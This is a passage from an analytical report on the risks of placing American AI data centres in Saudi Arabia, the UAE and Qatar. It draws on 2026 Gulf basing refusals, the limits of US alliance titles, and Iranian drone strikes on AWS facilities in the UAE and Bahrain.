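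A country can also host American bases and keep good relations with an American enemy. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a hawkish Washington think tank, made this case against Qatar in January, citing the Qatari prime minister's calls with senior Iranian officials on 13 and 15 January and Qatar's intense effort to talk the United States out of a strike on Iran (FDD 2026). This is thin evidence that Qatar in particular "stands with Iran", because Saudi Arabia and the UAE also lobbied Trump against the attack. But it does show that hosting 10,000 American troops did not stop Qatar from working against what Washington was about to do.

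### The January refusals and what happened to them

Hosting an American base had already exposed Qatar to attack. On 23 June 2025, two days after American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites, Iran fired missiles at Al Udeid, but Qatar continued to host the base. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Trump said that Iran had given notice of the attack to limit the harm, while Qatar said its defences had "successfully thwarted" it without casualties and reserved the right to respond.

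In January 2026, when another attack on Iran looked likely, Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Qatar, Kuwait and Oman reportedly told Washington that it could not use their bases or airspace to carry it out. According to Alhurra's account of the reports, the refusal also covered refuelling flights and any other logistical support. On 14 January, three diplomats told Reuters that some personnel had been advised to leave Al Udeid by that evening (Al-Monitor, 2026). Operations there were back to normal a week later, according to The New Arab's *US resumes normal operations at Al Udeid base in Qatar* (2026).

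The refusal to allow attacks from Gulf bases seems to have held on the first day. MEED concludes that none of the strike aircraft that opened the war on 28 February took off from a Gulf air base. The refusal to allow refuelling did not hold, because in March American tankers operated from Gulf bases on flight patterns that analysts linked to B-1 and B-2 bombers striking Iran. MEED puts the Gulf-based tankers at about a third of the US refuelling fleet at the peak. Some of the bombers could not have reached their targets without these tankers.

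There is good evidence that Saudi Arabia consented to American use of its bases. The kingdom let the US fly from Prince Sultan in support of the war and let aircraft from neighbouring countries cross its territory, according to bne IntelliNews. Middle East Eye's *'Punish Iran': Saudi Arabia and UAE inch closer to supporting US-Israeli war* cites US and Western officials who said that in March the kingdom also opened King Fahd Air Base at Taif, which is in the west of the country and farther from Iranian drones. A Western official said Riyadh had come to see the American war as a way to punish Iran for its attacks. The attacks continued, and on 27 March an Iranian missile strike on Prince Sultan wounded at least 10 Americans and damaged several refuelling aircraft, according to two US officials cited in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

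The UAE's statements of support are clearer than the available details about its airfields. Its foreign minister told the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, that the country was ready for the war to last up to nine months, according to a US official quoted by Middle East Eye. Anwar Gargash, an adviser to the Emirati president, said publicly that the UAE could join an American operation to regain control of the Strait of Hormuz. By then, the UAE had intercepted 338 ballistic missiles and 1,740 drones in three weeks.

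Qatar's position is the hardest of the three to judge. Gause writes that all the Gulf governments refused to let the United States launch attacks from their territory but allowed other uses such as refuelling, and he does not distinguish Qatar from the rest. Qatar kept the base open even though Iran struck it on the first day of the war and later hit the Ras Laffan gas complex, cutting the country's gas production by 17 percent for an expected three to five years. There is no comparable report of Qatar offering Washington a new base or support for a longer war.

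For a data-centre owner, these weeks show that a host may allow what it has publicly refused. Iran's attack made Saudi Arabia more cooperative. But it also gave the Saudis and the Americans a common enemy, which they would not have in a dispute over who gets to use a cluster.

### Project Freedom

Saudi Arabia's clearest refusal came in May, during the ceasefire. On Sunday 3 May Trump announced on social media that the US would guide commercial ships through the Strait of Hormuz, which Iran had largely closed. The operation, Project Freedom, gave the ships surveillance, firepower and American personnel on board. NBC News reported that the announcement surprised and angered the Saudi leadership, which told Washington that American aircraft could not fly from Prince Sultan or cross Saudi airspace to support the operation. A call between Trump and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman did not settle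 the matter. Trump paused the operation about 36 hours after it began, by which time two US-flagged ships had got through.

NBC's report of the refusal relied on two US officials, and two Saudi sources confirmed it in AFP's *Saudi banned US use of bases, airspace for Hormuz operation* (2026). One said the kingdom opposed the operation because its leaders expected it to fail and make the conflict worse. Both said American access to Saudi bases and airspace would continue for other purposes. It is less certain that the refusal forced the pause. Trump gave a different reason, that he wanted to see whether a peace agreement could be completed, and both may have mattered.

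A White House official said the allies had received advance notice. NBC's sources disagreed, saying Trump spoke to Qatar's leaders only after the operation had started and the US coordinated with Oman only after the announcement.

Saudi Arabia objected only to a particular use of its territory, which it had learned about late and expected to bring more Iranian fire. It did not object to the aim, and in the same week it joined the UAE, Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and the United States in submitting a draft UN resolution on freedom of navigation in the strait. Its refusal took effect within a day or so, and the US president could not persuade the crown prince to reverse it.

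Reports of another refusal followed in the middle of the month. Trump said he had put off a strike on Iran planned for a Tuesday because the leaders of Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Qatar had asked him to wait while negotiations continued. IBTimes UK's *Major Setback for US* says that Saudi Arabia and the UAE had also refused to let the United States use their territory or airspace for the strike. The Saudi claim is plausible, since AFP noted that the kingdom had said repeatedly that it would not allow attacks on Iran from its soil. The Emirati claim has little support beyond this article, which names no source for it. The safer conclusion is that all three asked for a delay and that the UAE may also have refused access.

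In May, Washington could not do without Saudi Arabia's large base and wide stretch of airspace beside the Gulf. Nobody knows what the UAE or Qatar would have done if the operation had depended on them to the same degree, so the episode does not show that Saudi Arabia is the least willing host.

### Gulf strikes on Iran

The UAE and Saudi Arabia, which refused to let the United States launch attacks from their territory, have reportedly attacked Iran themselves. The Wall Street Journal reported that the UAE struck several Iranian sites in April, and France 24 said these included an oil refinery on Lavan Island in the Gulf. Reuters, citing two Western and two Iranian officials, reported that Saudi Arabia had launched numerous unpublicised strikes on Iran in retaliation for attacks on the kingdom. It also reported that Saudi jets had bombed Iran-backed militias in Iraq. The Jerusalem Post gathered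 these reports in May.

Cooperation with Washington became open in the summer. On 28 July 2026, the United States and Saudi Arabia struck militia weapons and supply sites across Iraq after attacks on Saudi oil infrastructure and American interests, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Report, July 29, 2026* (2026). An Iraqi security force that includes many of the militias said the strikes had killed at least 20 of its members in seven provinces. The UAE acted less openly, providing targeting intelligence and defensive air cover for secret strikes on Iran by Bahrain and Kuwait after 11 July, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Report, July 24, 2026* (2026).

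ACLED, which collects data on armed conflicts, found that attacks on the UAE fell after the ceasefire, following direct negotiations between the UAE and Iran.

| State | Use of its bases for the war after 28 February | Response to US plans in May | Reported strikes of its own on Iran |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Allowed support such as refuelling, with few details public | Asked Trump to delay a strike; one weak report of refused access | Several sites in April |
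| Saudi Arabia | Allowed support flights and opened a further base at Taif | Refused Project Freedom; asked Trump to delay a strike | Numerous, unpublicised |
| Qatar | Allowed support such as refuelling, with few details public | Asked Trump to delay a strike | None |

Saudi Arabia most likely refused to join the escort mission for merchant ships in May because it wanted to choose for itself which risks to run. Timidity or sympathy for Iran is hard to accept as the reason, since the Saudis had already bombed Iran and later bombed Iran's allies in Iraq alongside the United States. They had picked or agreed to those risks beforehand, whereas Trump had announced the escort mission on social media.

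### Whether US forces left in July

On 25 July the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV published *US evacuates Al Udeid, Al Dhafra air bases in Qatar, UAE* (2026), which attributed the claim to an unnamed report. Tehran had an interest in the story because an American withdrawal from the Gulf was one of its conditions for ending the war. No first-hand account has confirmed that either base emptied that month. The claim is also hard to reconcile with one Iran's army had made a day earlier, that its drones had attacked US forces gathered at Al Udeid. The Institute for the Study of War could not verify the army's claim.

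Much of the reduction in American forces at the Gulf bases happened before July. In February The New York Times reported that hundreds of troops had left Al Udeid, but a US official quoted by Fox News denied it (Iran International, *Hundreds of US troops evacuated from Mideast bases amid Iran tension*). A later Washington Post investigation, published in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Pentagon weighing smaller U.S. military presence in Gulf once Iran war ends* (2026), supports the Times. It reported that CENTCOM evacuated many of its bases before the war because it judged them too vulnerable for normal staffing. One person familiar with the changes said that Iran "thinks we are in the traditional places", but that US forces were not there.

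Some forces also moved during the summer. DeCamp (2026) writes in *US Considers Reducing Persian Gulf Military Presence After Iran War* that the United States pulled many of its forces back to Jordan in the latest round of strikes. DeCamp is the news editor of Antiwar.com, which campaigns against American military intervention, but Abrams also describes aircraft moving to Israel and the use of bases in Jordan. Together, the reports are evidence of a large reduction in forces at the exposed Gulf bases over several months. They do not establish how many Americans remained at Al Udeid or Al Dhafra in July, and the Pentagon has kept the new positions secret to protect its troops.

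The February evacuations matter more to the argument about data centres than whatever happened in July. American commanders expected an attack and moved their people out of range, but a data centre cannot be moved. An owner who had counted on 10,000 troops next door would have found many of them gone by the time the missiles came, and the site would have depended mainly on the host's own air defences. Those defences did better than many had expected, and AGSI credits them with intercepting most Iranian missiles and drones without direct American help.

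### Where the bases may go

CENTCOM normally keeps about 40,000 troops at almost 20 sites between Jordan and Oman, and by May Iranian attacks had damaged or destroyed more than 200 US facilities. In August the Pentagon's policy office was studying whether to pull troops back from the Gulf. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had not ordered a formal review, and several people familiar with the work told The Washington Post that permanent changes were still distant. Admiral Bradley Cooper, who heads CENTCOM, supported discussing a move west.

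The proposals differ mainly in which country would gain. Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours military restraint, wants to close the bases nearest to Iran, such as those in Kuwait, and move the forces now in the UAE, Jordan and Bahrain to safer sites such as Prince Sultan. The Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a pro-Israel group, prefers Ovda Airbase in Israel. Michael Ratney, a former US ambassador to Saudi Arabia, has suggested Jordan, Israel or the Saudi Red Sea coast, while admitting that distance is not a perfect solution. Iran has hit Jordan and Israel too. Abrams would spread new bases across several countries.

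Israel is attractive partly because it might refuse fewer American requests. Kenneth McKenzie, a retired general who once commanded CENTCOM, favours looking at bases there because of the distance from Iran and because he expects the fewest restrictions on access, basing and overflight. Abrams warns that Saudi Arabia or Egypt might use a new base to extract concessions from Washington. Others in the administration worry that a larger presence in Israel would be exposed to Israeli espionage.

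Cost and the supply of interceptors may shape the future of US bases in the Gulf more than strategy does. AGSI's *U.S. Bases in the Gulf Have Lost Their Sanctuary*, published in November, cites a Pentagon estimate of at least $5 billion in damage to US bases. The war has used up between half and two thirds of the American stock of certain missile-defence interceptors, which could take at least five years to replace. The institute argues that Washington must therefore decide which bases it can defend and resupply through a long conflict before deciding where to rebuild.

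If the bases move west, Qatar has the most to lose, since Al Udeid is the main thing it offers the US military. The UAE would lose less, and Saudi Arabia could gain troops under several of the plans. None of this is settled, but a data centre that opens in 2028 should run for years after these decisions. If its owner chose the host country because it had an American base, that base might have only a caretaker staff by 2030.

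### From airspace to data centres

Saudi Arabia's reasons for refusing the US Air Force in May do not apply to an American company's data centre doing ordinary work. Project Freedom was likely to bring more Iranian attacks on the kingdom, and the Saudi government did not expect it to succeed. A cluster that trains a company's models brings in money and investment, and keeping it running provokes nobody.

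A host's limits on the use of its bases could extend to data centres if the owner changed what the chips were for. If an American company moved its Saudi cluster from commercial work to planning strikes for the Pentagon, Saudi Arabia would effectively be lending its territory to a military operation. Iran has already justified hitting a data centre in Bahrain by claiming that the American military used it. The Saudi government, which would not let tankers take off for an escort mission, might well refuse this too. Going by its conduct in May, it would probably forbid the new work and let the cluster's other work continue.

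The 2026 record offers almost no evidence about whether a host would seize American property. Saudi Arabia withheld permission but did not impound the American aircraft at Prince Sultan or expel their crews. That restraint is only mildly reassuring, because impounding another country's warplanes risks a war, unlike taking a company's servers.

The hosts' cooperation in the weeks after 28 February may also make them look more reliable than they are. If MEED is right, they cooperated partly because they could not stop the American forces already on their soil. They could quickly enforce an objection against a company such as OpenAI, which has no military force and depends on the host for power and visas.

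Warning the host in advance might help a chip owner more than a base would. In 2026 Saudi Arabia cooperated in operations it had agreed to but balked at one announced publicly without warning. A company that agreed with the host beforehand on how its chips could be used in an emergency would therefore have a better chance of cooperation than one that announced a change without consulting it. This would be harder during an AI takeoff, because a company that had just made a large advance would want to redirect its compute quickly and tell as few people as possible, and a foreign government would be among the last it would want to tell.

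## What alliance titles promise

A host can change its mind about American use of a base within a day, so a lasting written commitment would be valuable. The United States has given all three states titles that officials cite as proof of close ties. Qatar and Saudi Arabia are major non-NATO allies, and the UAE is a Major Defense Partner. President Trump also signed security documents for Qatar and Saudi Arabia in late 2025. The United States makes nearly all the commitments behind the titles, even though they sound like mutual alliances.

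### Major non-NATO ally status

A major non-NATO ally is a country outside NATO that qualifies for certain military and trade privileges under US law. Under Title 22 of the U.S. Code, the president can grant or end this status without a vote in Congress, but must notify Congress in writing at least 30 days ahead.

President Biden designated Qatar a major non-NATO ally on 10 March 2022 in a two-sentence memorandum, published in the Federal Register as *Designation of the State of Qatar as a Major Non-NATO Ally* (2022). Bahrain and Kuwait already had the status. President Trump announced Saudi Arabia's designation at a White House dinner on 18 November 2025 but did not formally make it until 13 January 2026, in the Federal Register's *Designation of the Kingdom of Saudi Arabia as a Major Non-NATO Ally* (2026). The UAE has never held the status, although the Obama administration considered designating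 the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar in 2015.

The privileges are smaller than they sound. The US defence secretary may lend an ally equipment only for joint research, development or testing under a written agreement, so an ally under attack could not use this provision to borrow a missile battery. Allies also get priority for surplus American arms, but the U.S. Code limits that priority to allies on NATO's "southern and southeastern flank", plus Taiwan and the Philippines. The Code does not specify whether the Gulf counts. Surplus arms transfers to all countries combined may not exceed $500 million a year, a small sum for governments that spend billions of dollars on new American weapons.

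The U.S. Code's law on joint research, *Cooperative research and development agreements*, also covers "any other friendly foreign country", so the UAE can take part without being a major non-NATO ally. The law firm DLA Piper's *Saudi Arabia’s designation as a major non-NATO ally* (2025) lists further benefits of the title. The United States may keep war stockpiles in the country outside American bases, local firms may bid to repair American military equipment, and exporters face fewer controls on space technology.

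Some of the better treatment in American arms law goes to countries that Congress has named individually. Congress can review and block Pentagon leases and loans of expensive equipment to other countries. The U.S. Code sets a higher threshold for this review for NATO members, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Israel and New Zealand, so many of their deals avoid it. Qatar is not on that list, although it had been a major non-NATO ally for years when the current edition of the Code came out.

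Major non-NATO ally status "does not entail any security commitment to the designated country", according to the State Department description quoted in Army Times' *The case for an enhanced major non-NATO ally status*. Defense Priorities' *Who is an ally and why does it matter* (2024) therefore classes these countries as "quasi-allies", which Washington supports but has no commitment to defend.

Washington also rarely takes the status away. Afghanistan is the only country to have lost it, and Biden ended it in September 2022, 13 months after the Taliban overthrew the government. Pakistan has kept it since 2004, even though American forces found Osama bin Laden living there in 2011. A host that mistreated an American company would have little reason to expect to lose the title.

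### The UAE's title and its chip terms

Major Defense Partner is a newer and vaguer title, held only by the UAE and India. Biden gave it to the UAE on 23 September 2024, during the first visit to Washington by an Emirati president. *Joint Statement by President Biden and President Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan* (Biden, 2024) promises "unprecedented cooperation" through joint training, exercises and other military contacts. It names no law that would put this into effect, and RUSI's *Defence and Connectivity* notes that the statement gives no further details. Bilal Saab, a consultant on the Middle East, told Breaking Defense (2024) that the title mainly authorises the Pentagon to "open new doors for military cooperation".

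In the same statement, Biden "strongly affirmed" the American commitment to the UAE's security and territorial defence. This went further than the law on major non-NATO allies, but it was one president's declaration and specified no action the United States would have to take.

Trump kept the title when he returned to office. In May 2025 the two defence ministers signed a letter of intent. Breaking Defense's *US and UAE ink agreement formalizing major defense partnership* (2025) describes the letter as formalising the partnership, while the National Guard Bureau's *Texas Guard Pairs with United Arab Emirates in State Partnership Program* (2025) describes it as a plan to create one. The UAE also has an older defence cooperation agreement, which the UAE Embassy's *UAE and US Defense Systems Cooperation* dates to 1994, with an update in 2019. It covers joint training, American equipment stored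 in the UAE and transfers of advanced weapons.

The UAE won the best chip terms without being a major non-NATO ally, partly because that title has no legal bearing on chips. Presidents designate such allies for the purposes of two laws, one on foreign assistance and one on arms exports. AI chips fall under separate Commerce Department export regulations. In November 2025, the month Trump announced the designation for Saudi Arabia, Commerce approved 35,000 chips each for Saudi Arabia's Humain and the UAE's G42.

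The Emirati title may have helped more. Commerce cited it when it relaxed the rules for the UAE in July 2026, and the Emirati ambassador in Washington, Al Otaiba (2026), also cited it in *UAE Welcomes US Decision to Advance Export Control Designation*. Commerce had set a precedent in 2018, when it moved India into the same favoured export group two years after India became a Major Defense Partner. But the UAE had held the title for more than a year when G42 received no more chips than Humain. The larger concession followed Emirati support for the United States in a war, large Emirati investments and G42's break with Huawei. The title probably gave officials a convenient justification for a decision they made mostly on other grounds.

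Military cooperation has also gone ahead without the better-known title. In July the UAE and the United States set up a task force on military uses of AI (Combs, 2026, *UAE and US to develop AI military applications*). In October the United States approved a $1 billion sale of rocket guidance systems to the UAE, according to CNA's *US approves $1 billion arms sale to UAE* (2026). However, the UAE's long-discussed purchase of F-35 fighters made no progress during Trump's visit in May 2025, and six months later he approved future F-35 deliveries to Saudi Arabia.

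### The executive order on Qatar

Trump signed *Assuring the Security of the State of Qatar* (Federal Register, 2025) on 29 September 2025. The order declares a US policy to "guarantee the security and territorial integrity" of Qatar against external attack. The United States is to treat an armed attack on Qatar's territory, sovereignty or critical infrastructure as a threat to its own peace and security, and to take "all lawful and appropriate measures" in response, including military ones if necessary. The order also directs the Pentagon to plan joint responses with Qatar in advance.

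The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, considered such an explicit guarantee unprecedented for an Arab country (*Why Trump’s Executive Order on Qatar Marks a Historic Shift*). Gambrell (2025) thought it unclear how much weight the pledge would carry (*Trump signs order vowing to defend Qatar*). Both judgements are reasonable, because the wording is strong but the president decides which measures are appropriate and nobody can enforce the order in court.

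The executive order on Qatar binds American departments and agencies and requires nothing of Qatar in return. It promises much more than Qatar's status as a major non-NATO ally, but it would be easier to cancel, because a later president could revoke it with a signature, without notifying Congress.

The order's mention of critical infrastructure matters to a chip owner because a large data centre could plausibly qualify, although the order does not define the term. An Iranian missile strike on an American cluster in Qatar might therefore be covered. The order covers only external attack, so it would not apply if Qatar cut off the cluster's power.

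### The US-Saudi defence agreement

Trump and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman signed the Strategic Defense Agreement on 18 November 2025. According to the White House's official summary, *President Donald J. Trump Solidifies Economic and Defense Partnership* (2025), the agreement strengthens deterrence, makes it easier for American defence firms to work in the kingdom and secures Saudi money towards US costs. The agreement also affirms that Saudi Arabia regards the United States as its primary strategic partner.

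The Soufan Center's *Saudi De-Facto Leader MBS Visit Cements Strategic Ties to Washington* (2025) described an American agreement to defend Saudi Arabia against threats. The White House summary contains no such promise, though the administration would have had reason to publicize one, at least to the Saudis. Until the agreement's text is published, it is safer to read it as not committing the United States to the kingdom's defense.

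When the United States wants a defence commitment to last, it normally makes a treaty, which needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate. There is no sign that the Senate has approved this agreement. A later president could probably withdraw from it after giving whatever notice the text requires. Even a treaty would not be permanent, since President Carter ended the mutual defence treaty with Taiwan on his own authority.

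| Instrument | Who is bound | To do what | How a president could end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major non-NATO ally status (Qatar, Saudi Arabia) | US government | Treat the country as eligible for certain privileges | 30 days' notice to Congress |
| Major Defense Partner status (UAE) | Nobody, in any way a court would enforce | Cooperate more closely on defence | By dropping it; the 2024 statement sets no procedure |
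| Executive order on Qatar | US departments and agencies | Respond to an external attack as the president judges appropriate | A new order, at any time |
| US-Saudi defence agreement | Both governments, on unpublished terms | Cooperate on defence, with Saudi Arabia sharing costs | Probably by withdrawing, subject to any notice period |

### Israel's strike on Doha

On 9 September 2025 Israel attacked Hamas leaders in Doha, Qatar's capital. The strike killed five members of Hamas and a Qatari security officer, according to JURIST's *Trump announces formal US commitment to Qatar*. By then Qatar had been a major non-NATO ally of the United States for three and a half years, and it hosted the largest American base in the region, a short drive from Doha.

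Israel is also a major non-NATO ally, and has been for much longer than Qatar. The status therefore gave Washington no reason to support one over the other, and it did not deter Israel from attacking Qatar. The White House press secretary called the attack an "unfortunate incident" and said that Trump had assured Qatar it would not happen again.

Twenty days later Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, telephoned his Qatari counterpart from the White House to apologise (Al Defaiya, *Trump Signs Executive Order to Guarantee Qatar’s Security*, 2025). Trump signed an executive order guaranteeing Qatar's security the same day. He would hardly have needed to if Qatar's existing status had offered real protection. But Qatar did get an apology and a new guarantee, which suggests that its relationship with Washington was more useful than its alliance title.

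### Iran's attacks in 2026

Iran's attacks a few months later tested the titles more broadly. Iran attacked Qatar, which had both the status and the order; Saudi Arabia, which had the status and the defence agreement; Kuwait and Bahrain, which had only the status; and the UAE, which had none of these. Whatever its priorities were, Iran did not spare the states with the most formal American commitments.

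The attack that damaged Qatar's Ras Laffan gas complex was the kind the executive order describes. It is hard to tell whether the order changed the American response, because the United States was already at war with Iran. The administration could say it was meeting its commitment by continuing a campaign it had started for other reasons. Qatar had tried to talk Trump out of that campaign, and the order gave it no right to be consulted.

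Public evidence also doesn't show that Washington protected the formal allies better than the UAE. The attacks might have been worse without the American pledges. Still, for a company choosing between the three countries, the titles would have been a poor guide to where missiles would land.

### Promises in one direction

The cases so far concern what the United States would do for a host. An American chip owner also needs to know what the host would do for it, which the titles do not specify. No published term in any of these instruments obliges the host to keep a data centre powered, admit the owner's engineers or let the owner remove its chips in a crisis.

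Two documents come a little closer to covering AI compute. Saudi Arabia signed a memorandum on AI alongside the defence agreement, and the White House describes the memorandum as protecting American technology from foreign influence. The UAE endorsed a set of common principles on AI in 2024, and the joint statement from that day mentions safeguards for advanced American technology. As described, both are mainly meant to keep the technology from third parties such as China, so a host could comply fully and still interrupt an American company's work.

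A full alliance would not protect American-owned property from the host government either, because mutual defence treaties cover attacks by outsiders. France was a NATO member in 1982 when it nationalised the French telephone-equipment subsidiary of the American company ITT. It paid compensation and remained an ally.

A guarantee might even make a host bolder. The order on Qatar sets no conditions on Qatari conduct, so a dispute over a data centre would not suspend it. To use the guarantee as leverage, a president would have to threaten to revoke it, perhaps while Iran was firing at a country where many American troops are based.

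### The relationship behind the title

Defenders of the titles can accept all this and still argue that a title is useful evidence. In their view, it marks a relationship that took years to build, and a government that values that relationship will avoid a fight over American property even if no clause requires it to. Bloomberg's *Trump Calls Saudi Arabia a Major Non-NATO Ally in Boost to MBS* (2025) reported that Trump called the designation "very important to them" when he announced it for Saudi Arabia. In October 2026, after months of Iranian attacks, Al Otaiba called the Emirati partnership with the United States "stronger and more determined than ever" (Combs, 2026, *UAE is powering along with US technology co-operation, Yousef Al Otaiba says*).

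American officials have also said that major non-NATO ally status creates duties on both sides. At Kuwait's ceremony in 2004, Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage spoke of "durable responsibilities", according to DVIDS's *Pentagon Ceremony Marks Kuwait as Major Non-NATO Ally*. Those responsibilities evidently left Kuwait some freedom. It kept the title even though it was reportedly among the states that refused in January 2026 to let the United States attack Iran from their territory. Saudi Arabia also kept the title, although it refused to support Project Freedom less than four months after being formally designated.

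In ordinary times, the relationship with Washington is probably enough to protect American data centres. All three governments want American weapons and chips, and seizing a data centre would put both at risk. But an alliance title adds little to what an observer could learn from the arms contracts and investments. Washington grants the title, so it is better evidence of what an American president wanted from the host at the time than of what the host would later do for an American company. The UAE has the weakest formal standing of the three but arguably as much to lose as either neighbour.

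Washington could ask a host for the missing promise to maintain power and access for American data centres during an emergency and to let the owners take their chips home. Saudi Arabia already accepts some obligations in its defence agreement, so a host could agree to these too. Future chip approvals would suit these terms because the host would still be waiting for deliveries.

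## Whether the sites can keep working under attack

A host government may fail to protect a data centre because it is unwilling or because it is unable. Bargaining can help only with an unwilling government, which might keep its missile batteries around its airports and palaces and leave an American company's site uncovered. A government that is willing but too weak needs more interceptors and stronger buildings. If it can't get them, the owner needs to host its computing in another country.

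Middle East Eye's *'Punish Iran'* reported in March that the United States had been unable to replenish the Gulf states' Patriot and THAAD interceptors. A host with few left has to choose between defending a desalination plant that supplies a city and a data centre that serves customers abroad. It would probably, and understandably, choose the desalination plant.

### What a cluster needs every hour

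A cluster with 1 GW of chips needs about 1.3 GW of electricity, roughly the output of one reactor at the UAE's Barakah nuclear plant. It can lose that supply if an attack hits a power station, the gas plant that feeds it, a substation or the line to the site. Batteries cover the first few minutes, and then diesel generators take over if the owner has bought enough. At full load, the generators would burn roughly 8 million litres of fuel a day, which would be hard to deliver in a war.

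Cooling is more exposed than the chips because the equipment that releases the heat has to stand in the open air, where blast and fragments can reach it. If the pumps stop, the chips have to shut down within minutes to avoid damage. Some cooling systems also use a lot of water, which in the Gulf comes mostly from desalination.

If a cluster loses its fibre links, users immediately lose access to any service it runs. It can keep training a model for a while, but its owner can't supervise the work or collect the result. On 6 April an Iranian drone targeted a telecommunications building in Fujairah, the emirate where many of the UAE's international cables come ashore.

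Large clusters also need a steady supply of replacement parts and people on site to fit them. *The U.S./Israel War against Iran and its Implications on GCC Security*, a Qatari study of the war's first two months by Cengiz, Battaloglu and Al Qawasmi, describes how both became harder to get. Qatar and the UAE closed their airspace for a time, while the Saudi airports at Riyadh and Dammam stayed open and took in stranded travellers. In March, Iran's Revolutionary Guards told employees of American companies to leave their Gulf offices. Qatar evacuated the district that houses its American universities, and some US firms in Saudi Arabia switched to remote work, but data centre staff cannot replace failed parts such as pumps remotely.

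### The attacks on Amazon's data centres

Amazon Web Services (AWS) divides each of its regions into availability zones, which are separate data centres, or groups of them, that can back each other up. Its UAE region had three. On the afternoon of 1 March, in AWS's words, "objects" struck one of them, "creating sparks and fire". According to an AWS notice quoted by 404 Media, the fire department then shut off the mains supply and the backup generators, and AWS had to wait for permission to turn the power back on. More generators would have made no difference, because the fire department cut the power to save the building.

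A facility in Bahrain lost power the next morning. AWS at first described the outage as a localised power problem. That night it said that drones had directly struck two of its facilities in the UAE and that another had landed near the Bahrain facility and damaged it. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), a copy of the company's notices, lists structural damage, disrupted power and water damage from firefighting. Two of the three Emirati zones were badly impaired. Customers had trouble with rented servers, file storage, databases and the console for managing them.

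Many customers had prepared only for a smaller failure. Standard backup plans move work to another zone in the same region, and TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that those plans failed when two zones went down at once. AWS told customers to move their work to the United States, Europe or Asia.

AWS's repair estimates kept growing. On 2 March it expected the Bahrain site to need "many hours", and about five hours later "at least a day". During the spring ceasefire it said restoring the UAE region would take several months, and it stopped billing customers there. By then Iran had attacked again. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* describes repeat strikes on Bahrain into early April, along with flooding from fire-suppression systems and mechanical cooling failures. The April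 damage disrupted a second Bahraini zone and took the whole Bahrain region offline.

On 15 September AWS announced that it could not recover data held only in one of the Emirati zones or only in Bahrain. Markovic (2026) notes in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* that AWS was still working on the other two Emirati zones, including the one that had run normally in the first days. AWS promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027. Nine months after the first strikes, it has given no date for full service in either country.

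The physical damage alone probably doesn't explain the whole delay. Tom's Hardware points out that new fighting could wreck any repairs and that a chip shortage could slow the supply of parts. Amazon may also have decided that its money was better spent elsewhere while Iran was still firing. An AI company would face the same choice, so the long outage is still a fair guide to what it should expect.

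Amazon said most of its customers had restarted in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). An AI company could protect its models the same way by copying them abroad every few hours, but finding a spare gigawatt of chips would be much harder.

The UAE and Bahrain appear to have been willing to protect these sites but unable to stop every drone. Both governments were under heavy attack, and there is no sign that either neglected the sites. AWS said it was working closely with local authorities.

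### Why Iran chose data centres

The Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked Amazon because it supported the US military. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) largely accepts that military use made the sites targets, and blames Washington for making the data centres serve both civilian and military customers. The magazine belongs to the Quincy Institute, which opposes most American military intervention. If military use is the main reason for the attacks, an owner could lower its risk by refusing military work and saying so publicly.

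CNN's David Goldman gives a different explanation in *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (Egypt Independent, 2026). He treats the attacks, like those on refineries and tourist sites, as part of a strategy of answering military force with economic pain. Iran's recent threats fit this explanation better. On 30 November Mohsen Rezaei, the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, threatened US-linked data centres if Washington ordered new strikes. In a CNN interview reported in *Iran threatens US-owned data centers* (Cook, 2026), he said Iran could cause the "greatest economic crisis of the century". He was threatening American investors, so a company can't avoid the threat by turning down a Pentagon contract.

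Iran makes many threats and claims of success, and both are easy to make. On 21 July it said it had destroyed Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain, but the report, *Iran strikes US assets across Gulf* (Times of Oman, 2026), relies on a statement by the Revolutionary Guards. Much of Amazon's Bahrain region had also been offline since April. The threats still deserve some weight, because Iran has already carried out this kind of attack and needed only a few drones to do lasting damage.

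### The threat to Stargate UAE and the new plan

In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target. It showed a map of the supposed site with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight". The location had not been public, but two people familiar with the project later confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra air base, which Iran attacked during the war.

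Being near the base probably adds some risk to the campus, since a missile aimed at the runway can miss, though air defences around the base might also give the campus some cover. Moving the campus away from the base would not make it safe, because 37 of the 42 sites targeted in the UAE by late March were civilian, according to the International Institute for Strategic Studies, cited by Cengiz and colleagues.

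Emirati officials began reviewing the 5 GW campus soon after the first attacks. Besides spreading the later phases around the country, they are considering putting some facilities underground and the most sensitive ones, such as those holding military data, inside mountains. The redesign also includes interceptors and jamming equipment against missiles and drones, and probably blast-resistant concrete and extra backup power and cooling. These details come from a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. Reuters could not establish how close the plan was to approval or how it would affect cost and schedule. G42 said work was proceeding as planned, and OpenAI said it was making "good progress".

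State-backed Emirati companies kept building on the site through the war and took steps to protect their workers at its height, according to people cited by Al-Eqtisadiah. The Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026) reported that OpenAI, the expected first tenant, had still not signed a lease in September. So G42 could be right about the construction even if the project had no firm customer.

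Of the proposed defences, thick concrete can stop fragments and perhaps a small drone, but a ballistic missile carries a far larger warhead. Burying the computer halls would protect the chips, which are the hardest part to replace. The cooling equipment would have to release its heat above ground, so an attacker could shut down the site by hitting that equipment. Burial would still be a real improvement, because the owner would then be waiting for new chillers instead of new chips.

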